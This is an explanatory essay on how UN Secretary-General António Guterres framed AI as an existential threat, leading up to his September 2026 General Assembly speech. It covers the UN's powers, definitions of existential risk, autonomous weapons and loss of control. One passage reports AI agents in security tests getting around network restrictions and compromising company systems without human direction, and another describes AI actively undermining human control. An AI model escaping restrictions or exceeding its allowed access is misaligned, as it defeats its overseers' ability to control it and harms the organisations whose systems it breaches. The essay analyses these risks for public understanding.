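# AI as an existential threat in António Guterres's September 2026 General Assembly speech

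## What a Secretary-General's speech can do, and what "existential threat" means

António Guterres, the ninth Secretary-General of the United Nations, gave his last opening address to the UN General Assembly in New York on 22 September 2026. Speaking about artificial intelligence (AI), he told world leaders that "the danger is technology without accountability" (ABC News, *UN chief says power has polarized the world*, 2026). He also urged the rivals in AI development to manage its risks together. At a press conference six days earlier, he had named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats" (Global Issues, *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly*, 2026). The ABC News account of the speech gives the three threats only in paraphrase.

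The UN Secretary-General is not a head of government, and his warning does not mean that a law will soon follow, though people new to the UN may assume so. The word "existential" is also easy to misread, since its use here does not mean that the UN has found human extinction likely.

### The office

*Chapter XV* of the United Nations Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's "chief administrative officer" and gives him few political powers. He reports to the General Assembly once a year. Article 99 lets him bring any matter that he thinks may endanger international peace to the Security Council, the fifteen-member body responsible for peace and security. Article 100 forbids him to take instructions from any government. The chapter does not let him make rules that bind states or companies.

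In an interview on 17 September, Guterres said that a Secretary-General has no army, no intelligence service and not much money, the Associated Press reported in *Preparing to leave office, with world beset by problems, UN chief talks* (2026). He named two powers that remain, to speak out on global issues and to convene the world's nations.

The point about the army needs a qualification, because the UN does have soldiers. Chesterman (2017), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume of essays on the office, calls the Secretary-General commander-in-chief of up to 100,000 peacekeepers, a figure from the years of Kofi Annan. But he cannot send them anywhere on his own authority. The Security Council sets up the missions, or the Assembly does when the Council is deadlocked, and the Secretary-General's staff then run them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the Role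 of the UN Secretary-General?*

The General Assembly, which Guterres addressed, can discuss almost any question and make recommendations on it, as the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly* sets out, but it does not pass laws. Each of the 193 member states has one vote and none has a veto. The Assembly's resolutions are generally non-binding, though they carry political and moral weight, according to the Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025). Decisions that bind states on peace and security come from the Security Council, where the United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom can each block a resolution. The United States and China are also the two countries at the centre of the competition over AI.

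The same five can also block a candidate for Secretary-General. The United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali in 1996, which showed his successors that they could lose the job by displeasing a permanent member. Guterres had no prospect of a third term in September 2026, so he was freer than most to annoy the powerful, but he had only a hundred days left to follow anything up.

Diplomats sometimes compare the Secretary-General to a secular pope, but Chesterman cites the retort of Brian Urquhart, a long-serving UN official, that this pope frequently lacks a church. In the same volume, Quang Trinh, who studied public statements on peace and security, concluded that they work best where no norm yet exists or where the leading states' interests are not at stake. Ian Johnstone argued there that a Secretary-General who wants to change norms does best to extend one that states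 already accept and to draw together the views of a group of governments, rather than invent a norm alone.

AI meets these conditions only partly. It still had few international rules in 2026, which helps Guterres, but the leading states had a great deal at stake, and the press conference of 16 September took place amid fears of an AI arms race between the United States and China. Johnstone's condition looks easier to meet, since Guterres could appeal to the Global Digital Compact, a text on digital technology that member states adopted in 2024.

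Drawing on an official history of UN political missions, the Global Observatory's *On UN Good Offices, the Less the Council Agrees* (2026) argues that the Secretary-General's independent political role becomes more central when the Security Council is divided, as it was in 2026. But that history concerns mediation, where a neutral go-between is useful to both sides, and the same may not hold for a public warning about a technology that both sides want. The major powers also increasingly bypassed the UN during Guterres's tenure, as CNA noted in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars* (2026). Guterres told the Associated Press that the organisation had "no leverage" on peace in Ukraine and the Middle East.

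The power to convene works more slowly, and only with the consent of governments. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through a resolution in August 2025, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Its forty experts assess evidence but do not set rules. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of all member states, first took place in Geneva in July 2026. A Secretary-General can press for such bodies and lend them staff, but he needs the Assembly's votes to create them.

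### The General Debate

The General Debate is the yearly series of speeches by world leaders near the start of the Assembly's session in September. Dickinson (2024) explains in *What to expect at the United Nations general debate* that each leader delivers a statement and no discussion follows, though a government that objects may use a right of reply at the end of the day. Brazil speaks first among the states, a custom dating back at least to 1955, and the United States speaks second as host. The fifteen-minute limit is voluntary, and many leaders overrun it.

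The Secretary-General speaks before all of them. The Charter requires him to report each year on the work of the organisation, and his speech formally introduces that report, according to The National. In practice, he surveys the state of the world. The address "traditionally sets the tone" for the week, Mishra (2025) wrote in *UN’s Guterres to world leaders*, an article for the UN's own news service.

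Leaders don't have to follow the tone of the speech or even address the official theme, which for 2026 was "Restoring trust, managing transformation", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly High-level Week 2026* (2026). No vote follows the speech, and no government is obliged to respond to it. News organisations also choose which parts to report. In *UN General Assembly begins general debate* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, quoted Guterres at length on a world with several centres of power but did not mention AI. The text of the speech is therefore poor evidence of its effect, which can only be seen in what governments said and did afterwards.

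### Existential risk and existential threat

The research term, "existential risk", is narrower than the political one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he kept both parts but specified that the extinction must be premature and the lost potential must be for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition in *The Precipice* (2020) to a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

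All three definitions require that the whole of humanity's future be at stake and that the loss be permanent. A war that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors could eventually rebuild. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if the population stayed the same size, and Ord accordingly counts an unrecoverable dystopia and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation alongside extinction. None of the definitions specifies a probability, so a risk can be existential even if it is very improbable.

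In political speech, an "existential threat" is a danger to the survival of a people, a state or humanity, and speakers often use the phrase even more loosely. The UN's programme for the week of Guterres's speech includes a high-level meeting on the "existential threats posed by sea level rise". The phrase is accurate for a country whose highest ground lies a few metres above the sea, because that country could lose all its territory. Humanity would survive that loss, so the threat fits the political sense but not the research definition. The impact of an asteroid ten kilometres across, about the size of the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, would fit both.

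The list of 16 September suggests that Guterres meant the looser sense, because deepening inequality can wreck societies and feed wars but does not by itself end the human future. He did use the researchers' noun, "risk", in the speech six days later, when he called on AI rivals to come together "to manage shared existential risks", according to ABC News. But a single noun, in a sentence that invoked the Cold War, is weak evidence that he had Bostrom's definition in mind. It is safer to judge each passage by the harm under discussion. Mass unemployment caused by AI may be grave without being existential in the research sense, while permanently losing the ability to control far more capable machines could be existential in either sense.

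### Will, could, and could if

People who argue about AI and human survival often defend one claim while their opponents attack another. The strongest claim is a prediction that AI will destroy humanity. A weaker one is that AI could destroy humanity, and that this possibility is real enough to deserve attention. A third is that AI could destroy humanity if certain safeguards are missing.

The Scientific Panel's statements are about what could happen. In June 2026 it warned that AI could do "catastrophic harm", either by itself or when used by malicious people. *From AI to 'killer robots'*, a page from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, reproduces the warning. In September the panel's experts declined to predict a severe loss of control, but they also declined to treat their uncertainty as a sign that the systems will stay controllable. Critics who respond that no one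 has shown the harm will happen tend to overlook that second point.

Guterres's sentence is conditional. *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) quotes the fuller version, in which he begins "The danger is not technology" and identifies the danger as technology without accountability, "capability without oversight" and decisions without transparency. Accountability here means that an identifiable person or body must answer for what a system does and can be made to put it right. Oversight means that people outside the system, or outside the company that makes it, can inspect, test and stop it.

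A little arithmetic shows what a conditional claim leaves open. Write C for a catastrophe and S for adequate accountability and oversight. Then

P(C) = P(C | no S) × P(no S) + P(C | S) × P(S)

where P(C | no S) is the probability of catastrophe if the safeguards are missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this is 10 per cent, that safeguards would cut it to 1 per cent, and that the chance of having them is one half. The overall risk is then 5.5 per cent. Someone who accepts the 10 per cent can still be fairly calm, by believing that governments and companies will put the safeguards in place.

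The last term is the harder one. Locating the danger in technology *without* accountability suggests that accountability would remove most of it, so that P(C | S) is small. That claim is as much about engineering as about politics. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI left open whether safeguards designed today will work once AI agents can understand and plan around them. If they don't, a company could be held accountable for everything its system does and still be unable to stop it. Guterres's wording is therefore milder than a prediction of doom, and in this respect more optimistic than the evidence the UN's own panel had published the day before.

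### Runaway AI and loss of control

"Runaway AI" is Guterres's phrase for AI that advances or acts faster than people can understand or govern it, whether or not any machine has escaped containment. He used "runaway" in this sense in Geneva in July, when he said AI was advancing "at runaway speed" and its deployment was outstripping everyone, "including the people building it" (Guterres, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

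The Scientific Panel defines loss of control over an autonomous AI system as the point when people can no longer count on being able to steer it, limit it or shut it down. The House of Lords Library, the research service of Britain's upper house, draws on the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 to describe two ways this can happen. Loss of control is passive when people stop overseeing the system properly because its decisions are too fast or opaque to follow, because they trust it too much, or because competition pushes them to automate more than they can supervise. It is active when the system itself undermines human control.

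A small example of the active kind occurred in mid-2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI recounts in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) got around network restrictions during security tests at the developer OpenAI. They compromised parts of its systems and those of another company, Hugging Face, while no human directed the individual steps. The activity was stopped, so the failure of control was limited and temporary.

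Runaway AI makes loss of control more likely, especially passive loss of control, because oversight takes time and a race leaves little time for it. But a loss of control can be local and brief. It becomes existential in the research sense only if it is so widespread and lasting that humanity cannot recover. Evidence that AI is moving too fast does not by itself show that people are losing control of it. Similarly, if an agent escapes its restrictions for some weeks, that does not show it could keep power against people trying to take it back.

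## 2017 to 2024: from promise and disruption to the scientists' warning of extinction

In his first speech at the opening of a General Debate, the *Secretary-General's Address to the General Assembly* (2017), Guterres listed seven "threats and tests", beginning with nuclear weapons. AI came under the sixth, the dark side of innovation, alongside cyberwarfare, the dark web and genetic engineering. He thought AI could boost development and improve lives spectacularly, but he warned about what it might do to jobs and the social fabric, not about runaway machines. He said such advances could cause incalculable damage unless people handled them responsibly.

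He gave this as his own assessment and cited no scientists. He said that governments and international organisations were not ready and that the old forms of regulation no longer worked. As a modest remedy, he proposed that the UN serve as a forum where states, companies, academics and civil society could discuss what to do.

In Geneva in July 2026, Guterres quoted the passage to the assembled governments and recalled that only two other leaders had mentioned AI in 2017. In the English he used there, AI was a "game changer" that might have a dramatic impact on labour markets and on "global security". But he had originally delivered the passage in French, which says *la société mondiale* (world society) instead of global security. The difference is small, but there is better evidence from 2018 that he treated AI as a security problem early on.

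The 2017 list already included all three threats that Guterres would single out in September 2026. Climate change was fourth, inequality fifth and technology sixth, but he did not call any of them existential at the time.

A year later, in his *Address to the General Assembly* (2018), Guterres cut the list to two "epochal challenges", climate change and the new risks that came with technology, and described only the first as a "direct existential threat". In the English text he warned of "runaway climate change", and in the French he spoke, he said the world risked losing control of the situation. He was already using the language of runaway change and lost control, but about the climate. The dangers he saw in technology were mostly social: disappearing jobs, retraining on a scale nobody had imagined, cybercrime and disinformation. He suggested that governments might eventually have to consider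 a universal basic income.

### Killer robots

He made an exception for weapons. In the same 2018 speech, he said that weapons able to select and attack a target on their own could trigger new arms races and make it harder to keep conflicts from escalating. *Machines with Power, Discretion to Take Human Life Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant* records his speech that November to the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, where he went further and said international law should ban such weapons. He continued to call them politically unacceptable and morally repugnant, including in Geneva in 2026.

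In Lisbon he treated these weapons as part of a wider problem of human agency and control. Guterres objected that no person decides on the particular killing, so nobody is accountable for it. This differs somewhat from the loss of control that AI researchers worry about, because a killer robot may do exactly what its designers intended, and its owners may be able to switch it off whenever they like.

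He also wanted binding law for weapons. For most other technologies, he preferred codes of conduct and protocols that governments would work out with companies and scientists. He thought treaties were too slow for these, because everything would have changed by the time countries had drafted, approved and ratified a convention.

The forum for negotiating such law was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, where a group of government experts was already discussing autonomous weapons. In a March 2019 message to the group, *Machines Capable of Taking Lives without Human Involvement Are Unacceptable*, Guterres wrote that he knew of no state or armed force in favour of fully autonomous weapons. He quoted with approval a principle from the group's work the year before, that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". "Accountability"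 was later the central word of his 2026 speech. But he acknowledged in the message that some governments wanted new law and others wanted only political guidelines.

A government can disapprove of a weapon, or say it does, and still refuse to sign a binding agreement against it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, had reported in 2018 that France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected negotiating a treaty. The Convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block the start of negotiations.

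In July 2023, in his policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace*, Guterres asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026 prohibiting weapon systems that work without human control or oversight and that no one could use in compliance with the laws of war. Human Rights Watch called this timeframe bold in *Protect Humanity from Killer Robots* (2023). In October, he and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, repeated the deadline and asked for restrictions on autonomous weapons as well as prohibitions, according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

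In late August 2026, with four months left, the UN and the Red Cross were still calling for negotiations to begin (The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Eight years of plain speaking had achieved little, which fits Quang Trinh's conclusion that a Secretary-General's public statements work best where the leading states don't have much at stake.

### The Great Fracture and the four horsemen

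AI appeared in a different kind of warning in Guterres's *Address to the 74th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2019). He told world leaders that he feared a "Great Fracture", in which the two largest economies would build separate and competing worlds, each with its own currency, trade rules, internet and AI. He conceded that the risk "may not yet be large". The danger in this warning is the rivalry between the blocs, and AI is one of several things each bloc would keep for itself. His remedy was a single world economy under common international law, with strong multilateral institutions.

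A year later, Rappler reported, he linked the fracture to the danger of "a new Cold War" without naming the United States or China. He did not argue in 2019 that a split would make AI itself more dangerous. There is an obvious case that it would, because two blocs without common rules have little reason to wait for the results of each other's safety tests.

In January 2020, in his *Secretary-General's remarks to the General Assembly on his priorities for 2020*, Guterres named four threats to the progress and possibilities of the century: geopolitical tension, the climate crisis, global mistrust and "the dark side of the digital world". He called them "four horsemen", after the horsemen who herald the end of the world in the Book of Revelation. The speech was less alarming than that image, and he called only the climate crisis "existential".

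Under the digital heading, he complained that technology was advancing faster than people could respond to it or even comprehend it, which is close to what he would mean by "runaway" in 2026. He said AI was producing "breathtaking capacities and alarming possibilities", but most of the harms he listed were done by people: crime, incitement, faked information and invasions of privacy. He asked for new kinds of education and social protection for an age of automation, rules in cyberspace, and an immediate ban on killer robots. In September, in the United Nations' *Secretary-General’s Address to the General Assembly* (2020), he included COVID-19 as a fifth horseman.

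### The extinction statement of May 2023

Until then, Guterres had spoken about AI mostly on his own authority. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, according to the figure he later gave the Security Council, and within half a year some of the people who had built the technology were issuing stronger warnings than his.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies "such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction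 Statement Press Release* (2023), professors from Chinese universities also signed, but no leader of Meta did. Bengio later became co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel.

Extinction plainly meets the research definition of existential risk. The sentence gives no probability, date, policy or account of how AI might kill everyone, so people who disagreed about all of those could sign it. It also does not claim that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war. A signatory could think nuclear war far likelier and still want both treated as priorities. The Center's own headline was less careful and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

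Some of the signatories ran companies that were building the systems in question, so a reader could take their signatures as a confession or as an advertisement for the power of the product. The academics who signed are less open to that suspicion, which makes their signatures better evidence that the worry was sincere. A sincere worry can still be wrong, and the statement offered no argument that an outsider could check.

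### What Guterres said on 12 June 2023

Less than two weeks later, Guterres met reporters in New York to launch a policy brief on disinformation and hate speech on digital platforms, and he discussed AI in his introductory remarks. In the UN's transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he says that the alarm bells over generative AI are "loudest from the developers who designed it". He says these scientists and experts have called on the world to act and have declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on a par with" nuclear war. He adds, "We must take those warnings seriously."

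The scientists had called for extinction from AI to be treated as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Guterres left out pandemics and said the scientists had declared AI and nuclear war equal threats. The press report *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* (Massoud, 2023) went further, presenting the comparison in its headline and opening sentence as Guterres's own warning and quoting his attribution to the scientists only later in the article.

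Al Jazeera reporter James Bays pointed out that Guterres had been quoting scientists and experts, and asked for his own assessment of the challenges and opportunities. Guterres began with the opportunities in health, the environment and education. He then said that AI's "serious problem" was "the possible removal of human agency", which he considered the central question. He took the experts' testimonies seriously, but said that possible future catastrophes should not distract anyone from a digital world that was already contributing to people being killed and having their rights violated. He added that everything possible must be done to stop AI from abolishing human agency and creating "a monster that nobody will be able to control".

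So he attributed the view to the scientists without endorsing it, and said "I take them seriously," as a careful official would of experts whose claim he can't assess himself. Invited directly to say that AI threatened human survival as nuclear war does, he answered with a different worry. The monster is the part of his answer closest to the scientists' view, since many of them fear a system that nobody can control. But he mentioned it as an outcome to prevent, and he said nothing about extinction or how likely it was.

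His remedies that day were also cautious. He supported the idea of an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, but stressed that only member states could create one. When another reporter asked about the pause in AI development proposed by some technology executives, he called it an interesting idea that would not solve the problem, because everything could go on as before afterwards. He announced he would appoint an advisory body on AI. He said those at the front line of AI development were the first to say that regulation was needed, but added that it was "not clear what exactly some of them mean".

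### The Security Council and the General Assembly, 2023

On 18 July the United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first debate on AI. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) again attributed the most serious claim to others, saying that AI's creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". This time, however, he inferred a duty to act from their warning, saying that without action the Council's members and the UN would be derelict in their responsibilities to present and future generations.

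He then went a little further, arguing that the UN Charter's concern for succeeding generations gives the organisation a mandate to reduce long-term global risks, and that "AI poses just such a risk". A long-term global risk need not be existential. It could be grave and lasting but survivable, like antibiotic resistance. Even so, he was now giving his own view of the risk from AI, whereas in June he had reported the views of others.

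He described the dangers of people misusing AI in the most detail. He said terrorists, criminals or states could use it to cause "horrific levels of death and destruction", and he found its interaction with nuclear weapons and biotechnology deeply alarming. He was also very concerned about malfunctioning systems. Besides the deadline for killer robots, he wanted a new UN entity on AI and a general principle that humans should never give up control of nuclear weapons. He closed by asking the Council for common measures on the "transparency, accountability, and oversight of AI systems". More than three years later, in September 2026, he used the same three nouns to say what was missing.

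In September, opening the General Debate, Guterres told world leaders that they faced "a host of existential threats", ranging "from the climate crisis to disruptive technologies", this time without attributing the claim to scientists (United Nations, *Address to the General Assembly*, 2023). But "disruptive technologies" is a loose category, and the phrase comes in a passage about the state of world politics. When he reached AI itself, speaking in Spanish, he introduced it as a threat to human rights. He said generative AI held great promise but could also take humanity across the Rubicon and into a danger greater than it can control. He then quickly returned to existing harms, such as surveillance and the spread of hatred and falsehood through AI. He still called the overheating planet "the most immediate threat to our future".

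So Guterres had accepted the label for technology in general but had not adopted the scientists' claim about AI and extinction. A listener could easily miss the difference. The Washington Times (2023) treated the idea of a global AI organisation as a key message of the speech, though Guterres had said only that some people were calling for one and that the UN was ready to host the discussion.

### The Advisory Body and the Global Digital Compact

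The remedies Guterres could deliver were slower. In October 2023 he launched the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which brought together experts from different sectors to recommend how the world might govern AI. He could appoint the body himself because it had no authority over anyone. At the press conference, recorded in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, he described the surreal experience of watching himself, through an AI app, give a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he does not speak.

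The Global Digital Compact needed the approval of member states, who adopted it in September 2024 at the Summit of the Future, a UN meeting of world leaders. They also adopted a broader text, the Pact for the Future. Guterres had wanted such a compact to reduce the risks of digital technology and spread its benefits. In 2026 he described the two texts as the mandate for the UN's later work on AI, and the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue both grew out of them. Neither text gave anyone the power to inspect or stop an AI system.

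### 2024: AI and the bomb

AI had been compared to the nuclear threat in 2023, and in June 2024 Guterres linked the two dangers. In a video message to the Arms Control Association, an American group that works on nuclear and other weapons, he warned that the spread of AI multiplies the threat of nuclear war and that humanity is "on a knife's edge", according to The Guardian's *Guterres warns humanity on ‘knife’s edge’ as AI raises nuclear war threat* (2024).

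The warning was Guterres's own, and it concerned human survival more directly than anything he had said about AI before. But the catastrophe he described was a nuclear war. AI makes such a war more likely, and it could do so without escaping human control, for instance if a government relied on a faulty system to detect incoming missiles. He therefore pleaded with the nuclear-armed states to promise one another not to use the weapons first, a pledge that would reduce the danger whatever happened to AI.

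His General Assembly address that September, two days after the Compact was adopted, went further than his 2023 address. He now counted the rapid advance of technology, and AI in particular, as an existential threat alongside the climate crisis. He objected that a handful of companies had gathered enormous power over AI with little accountability, and he asked for a global approach, worked out at the UN. He warned that without one, AI could itself cause the Great Fracture, whereas in 2019 he had described AI as only one of the things the fracture would divide.

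In December 2024 Guterres returned to the subject of war at the Security Council. UN Geneva's *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* reports that he called recent conflicts testing grounds for military AI. He was especially alarmed that states might integrate AI with nuclear weapons. He renewed his call for a ban on killer robots and asked for international guardrails without delay. He also said that an algorithm whose workings nobody can see must never decide humanity's fate. He was demanding that people keep control over decisions to use force, though out of context the line sounds like a warning about machines taking over.

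## January 2025 to July 2026: the warning in Guterres's own voice

Guterres called AI an existential threat on his own account in January 2024, eight months before he did so in his September General Assembly address. He was speaking in Davos, Switzerland, at the World Economic Forum, a yearly meeting of business and political leaders. He said the world seemed powerless to act together against "serious, even existential threats", which he identified as "runaway climate chaos" and the "runaway development" of AI without guard rails (United Nations, *Special Address to the World Economic Forum*, 2024). He did not attribute the claim to scientists, as he had in June 2023, and he applied to AI the word "runaway", which he had used about the climate in 2018.

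His specific complaints in that speech were milder. He said that each new version of generative AI raised the risk of serious unintended consequences, that AI would probably worsen inequality, and that some powerful technology companies were pursuing profit with a clear disregard for human rights. He gave the warning far more prominence in January 2025, in two speeches a week apart.

### Four ills and two threats

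The Secretary-General presents his priorities to the General Assembly every January. In *UN Secretary-General António Guterres's Address On 2025 Priorities* (2025), he said a modern Pandora's box had let loose four ills in particular: runaway conflicts, rampant inequalities, the raging climate crisis and "out-of-control technology". He said these threats could at best disrupt everything the UN was trying to do and at worst "upend our very existence".

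That range is very wide, and Guterres did not say where each of the four fell within it. Removing conflict from the list leaves the three threats of 2026.

He gave biased algorithms and data privacy as examples of AI's challenges, and said only near the end of the passage that humanity's hand must be "firmly in control of technology". He asked the Assembly to set up the Scientific Panel without delay and to start the Global Dialogue that year, and he wanted help for developing countries to use AI. On climate, he gave governments a target of cutting emissions by 60 per cent from 2019 levels by 2035, but he proposed no equivalent limit on what anyone could build with AI. This may be because the speech sets out the UN's programme for the year, and member states had already agreed on a panel and a dialogue in the Global Digital Compact.

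He was blunter in Davos on 22 January. In *Davos 2025* (2025), Guterres recalled living under the shadow of nuclear annihilation during the Cold War and said that "when it comes to existential threats, nuclear is no longer alone". He then named "two new and profound threats", the climate crisis and "the ungoverned expansion of artificial intelligence", and later introduced AI as "the second area of existential concern". The word "existential" was therefore his own, which was unclear from some news reports that had him saying the climate crisis and ungoverned AI *could* be existential threats.

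The UN's news service summarised this as "two existential dangers" (United Nations, 2025), while the UN's record of the trip, *Activities of Secretary-General in Switzerland, 20-24 January*, used "two profound threats". Both summaries are fair, since he used both adjectives.

In Davos, Guterres put AI and nuclear weapons in the same category in his own name, whereas in June 2023 he had left the comparison with nuclear war to the scientists. But he did not explain how AI might threaten human existence. The harms he listed were deception, disrupted economies and labour markets, lost trust in institutions, "chilling effects on the battlefield" and deeper inequality. He also limited his warning to *ungoverned* AI, and went on to describe the governance that the UN was preparing.

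### After Davos

Guterres did not call AI "existential" again in any of nine major speeches and statements between February 2025 and July 2026, although AI was the main subject of seven of them.

The first came three weeks after Davos, at an AI summit in Paris that France and India hosted. In his *Secretary-General's remarks at AI Action Summit*, Guterres asked whether the world was ready for the future and answered that it might not even be ready for the present. But the danger he described was a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". He said that a few held power over AI while most developing countries were left out, and he ended by asking who decides which problems AI should solve, who benefits and who is harmed by its mistakes.

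On 26 August the General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), establishing the two bodies Guterres had asked for in January. He called the decision a "pathbreaking milestone" in a statement from his spokesman, *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation*.

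Four weeks later, in the *Secretary-General's address to the Opening of the General Debate* of 23 September 2025, Guterres put five choices to world leaders. Technology came fourth, after peace, human rights and climate. He said AI was "rewriting human existence in real time", by which he meant how people learn, work and communicate, and what they can trust. He said the question was how to steer AI, not how to stop it.

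Guterres still used some grave language in the passage, saying that technology must be "our servant – not our master" and warning of tools for mass surveillance, mass social control, mass disruption "and even mass destruction". He was describing tools that people use, and did not suggest that AI systems might themselves resist control. The line about servants and masters leads into a demand that technology promote human rights, dignity and agency. He also said that nobody should deploy a system without "transparency, safety, and accountability", which is close to the central sentence of his 2026 warning.

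### Two meanings of human control

The next day the Security Council debated AI again, and the meeting showed that Guterres and the scientists meant different things by human control.

Mishra's *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council* reports the four priorities that Guterres gave governments: human control over the use of force, coherent global rules, reliable information in conflicts, and a narrower gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries. He repeated his December 2024 line that humanity's fate "cannot be left to an algorithm", and said that any decision to use nuclear weapons "must rest with humans – not machines". He still hoped for a binding treaty on killer robots by the end of 2026.

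Guterres was asking governments to keep certain decisions for people, which a government can do by ordering its armed forces not to delegate them to AI. Yoshua Bengio, who spoke next, doubted that people who wanted to control AI would always be able to. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he told the Council that scientists did not know how to design AI that would reliably follow instructions and not harm people. If capabilities grew past human levels without such guarantees, he said, AI could come to "operate irreversibly outside of anyone's control", which would put all of humanity at risk. He asked the Council to plan for this even if the probability was small.

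Bengio's warning fits the research definition of existential risk because the loss he describes would be permanent and affect all of humanity. Guterres's rule that people must make nuclear decisions would not prevent that loss, since the rule has no effect if the system no longer obeys people.

The United States rejected this way of thinking. According to the United Nations' summary, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*, its representative called ideological fixations on "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress and opposed any attempt by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The same summary opens by saying that AI's misuse or weaponisation could pose "an existential threat to humanity", but it attributes this to the speakers in general, and Guterres did not use the phrase.

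On 25 September Guterres formally launched the Global Dialogue in New York, just over nine months before its first session. He was upbeat in his *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*, saying that the Scientific Panel would be the world's "early-warning system" and would help separate "foresight from fear".

### Billionaires, hype and fear

Guterres treated AI much less as a danger in its own right in his last priorities speech, *Secretary-General's remarks to the General Assembly* (January 2026). A year earlier, he had named technology as one of four ills that might upend human existence. Now he used AI as an example of the power of the very rich. He said that the top one per cent held 43 per cent of global financial assets and that the ultra-wealthy and their companies were "calling the shots like never before". AI and the algorithms shaping people's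 lives were, he said, too consequential for a few companies to control or to optimise only for "attention and outrage". He called the concentration of wealth and power, rather than AI itself, a "clear and present danger" to the UN Charter and its promise of equal rights.

He repeated the complaint in New Delhi in February, at the first AI summit in the global South. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, Guterres said that the future of AI could not be left "to the whims of a few billionaires". He asked for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. He also said that the world must "replace hype and fear with shared evidence", although he had compared AI to the nuclear threat thirteen months earlier.

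At a side event the next day he was more worried. He said AI was outpacing "our collective ability to fully understand it, let alone govern it", according to UN News' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026). That is almost exactly what he means by runaway AI. He added that human control must be "a technical reality – not a slogan". This was closer to Bengio's point, because it implies that writing control into rules is not enough. But he asked for human oversight of important decisions in courts, healthcare and lending, and a right for people to challenge those decisions and get answers.

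In March, at the Scientific Panel's first meeting, he told the experts they were "in a race against time", but also warned that he had seen "how quickly fear can take hold when facts are missing or distorted" (UN News, *'The world is looking to you for clarity', UN chief tells AI experts*, 2026).

He was probably restrained because he was setting up a panel whose value depended on governments trusting it to be neutral. If he had announced beforehand that AI threatened human existence, a sceptical government could have said that the panel's conclusions were already written. This is a guess, but it fits the timing. On 1 July, after receiving the panel's first report, he told governments "Do not wait" and said "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). He concluded that the longer AI advanced without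 shared rules, the less say governments and people would have in the outcome.

### Geneva, 6 July 2026

He developed that thought five days later, when he opened the first session of the Global Dialogue. The speech was his most alarming on AI since Davos, and in some ways it went further.

Guterres began with how fast AI had spread, saying it had reached a billion people in two years, while the internet had taken fifteen. He said this was in effect an experiment on whole societies, run "without a plan and without consent". The objection about consent would hold even if AI turned out to be safe, because the people affected had never agreed to take part.

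He then said that AI systems were "no longer tools awaiting instruction", since they were writing code, acting online and making choices with less and less human oversight. Institutions built to govern machines that follow commands, he said, were "not ready for machines that decide". The dangerous decisions in his September 2025 speeches had mostly been ones that people might hand over to a machine, such as whether to fire a weapon, but in Geneva he described machines that were already making choices in ordinary civilian use.

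He also said that "some lines, once crossed, cannot be uncrossed", without specifying which, and that this might be "the last generation" with any power over the terms of life alongside machines. Permanence is half of the research definition, and it was missing from the list of harms he gave in Davos. It is less clear whether his warning meets the other half, the scale of the loss. He feared that humanity might survive but lose its say for good, and whether Bostrom or Ord would count that as existential depends on how bad the terms turned out to be. He did not use the word "existential" in Geneva, although the danger he described there was closer to the research definition than anything he described in Davos, where he did use it.

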